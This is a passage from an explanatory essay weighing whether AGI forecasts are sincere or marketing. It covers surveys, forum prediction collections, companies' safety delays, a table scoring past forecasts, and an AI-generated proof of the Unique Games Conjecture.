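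Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them. Lab leaders would then be more optimistic than professors even if everyone were sincere. The leaders could still be wrong, since a group selected for optimism will tend to be too optimistic.

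Most academics did disagree with the companies at the time. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which Barfield reported in March 2025, over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The statement concerned a method, not a date, so a researcher could agree with it and still expect AGI by 2030 from some new technique. Skeptics nonetheless cite the result as a rejection of the companies' forecasts. Researchers also answered in early 2025, before most of the results that now bear on the question.

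Many people who don't run AI companies also expect AGI fairly soon. The writer jessicata collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. In the 2025 collection, the blogger Scott Alexander thought AI would be able to replace more than half of humans within five years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a median date of 2031 for a typical definition of AGI. Thane Ruthenis expected the labs' timelines to have almost nothing to do with what happens, but still thought AGI might come around 2030 or later in the 2030s. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance by 2028. The outsiders' dates are mostly only a few years later than the insiders'.

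This is the best reply to the claim that AGI forecasts are only marketing, though it has limits. jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample, and many of the outsiders in it read and argue with one another. People who write about AI for a living also gain readers when AI seems important, although none of the outsiders needs to pay for a data center.

Actions that set a company back should count for more than its statements. Fried reports that OpenAI held back Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that privately thought its models were harmless would have had less reason for either delay.

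Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that warnings are part of a sales technique in which the company presents its product as too dangerous to trust to anyone else. That is possible, and a six-week delay is a fairly easy way to look responsible. Still, the delays are decent evidence that the companies take their models' dangers seriously, though much weaker evidence that AGI is near, because a model can be dangerous at hacking without being general.

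### Which forecasts came true?

Some of the forecasts have now come due. jessicata scored the ones about 2025, and the later verdicts below rest on results from 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years early |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Few areas of intellect remain beyond machines | 1990s | Wrong |
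| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | 2025 | "Mostly false" |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Early |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than four of a set of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
| Emad Mostaque, 2025 | AI probably does any screen-based job better, faster and cheaper | 2026 | Early |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians emerge | 2026 | Right |
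| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Too cautious |

jessicata found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, with the caveat that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect a lot. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading skeptic, did better than Musk. Amodei's forecast about code failed on its date, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, was too early by a wider margin, since even Fable 5.2 fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

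The last two rows are the hardest for skeptics to explain. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as the notoriously difficult problems called NP-hard. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described the result in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

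A year earlier, OpenAI had predicted only very small discoveries for 2026 and "more significant" ones for 2028 and beyond. It had underestimated its own progress by about two years, which is evidence against the claim that it exaggerates to raise money.

None of this shows that the Astra declarations are true. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet to learn. The Unique Games proof is some evidence against Goertzel's complaint about creativity, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't address Bach's objection.

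Several of the best-known statements can't be scored as right or wrong. Altman's claim to know how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" has no date, and people have never agreed on what AGI means. Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which almost no outcome would disprove. Hassabis's "few years" is also too vague to score, but he has made another forecast that people will be able to check. In 2025 he proposed, as a benchmark for AGI, a system that can invent a scientific idea on the level of the Riemann hypothesis, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. He guessed that such a system was three to five years away, which means 2030 at the latest.
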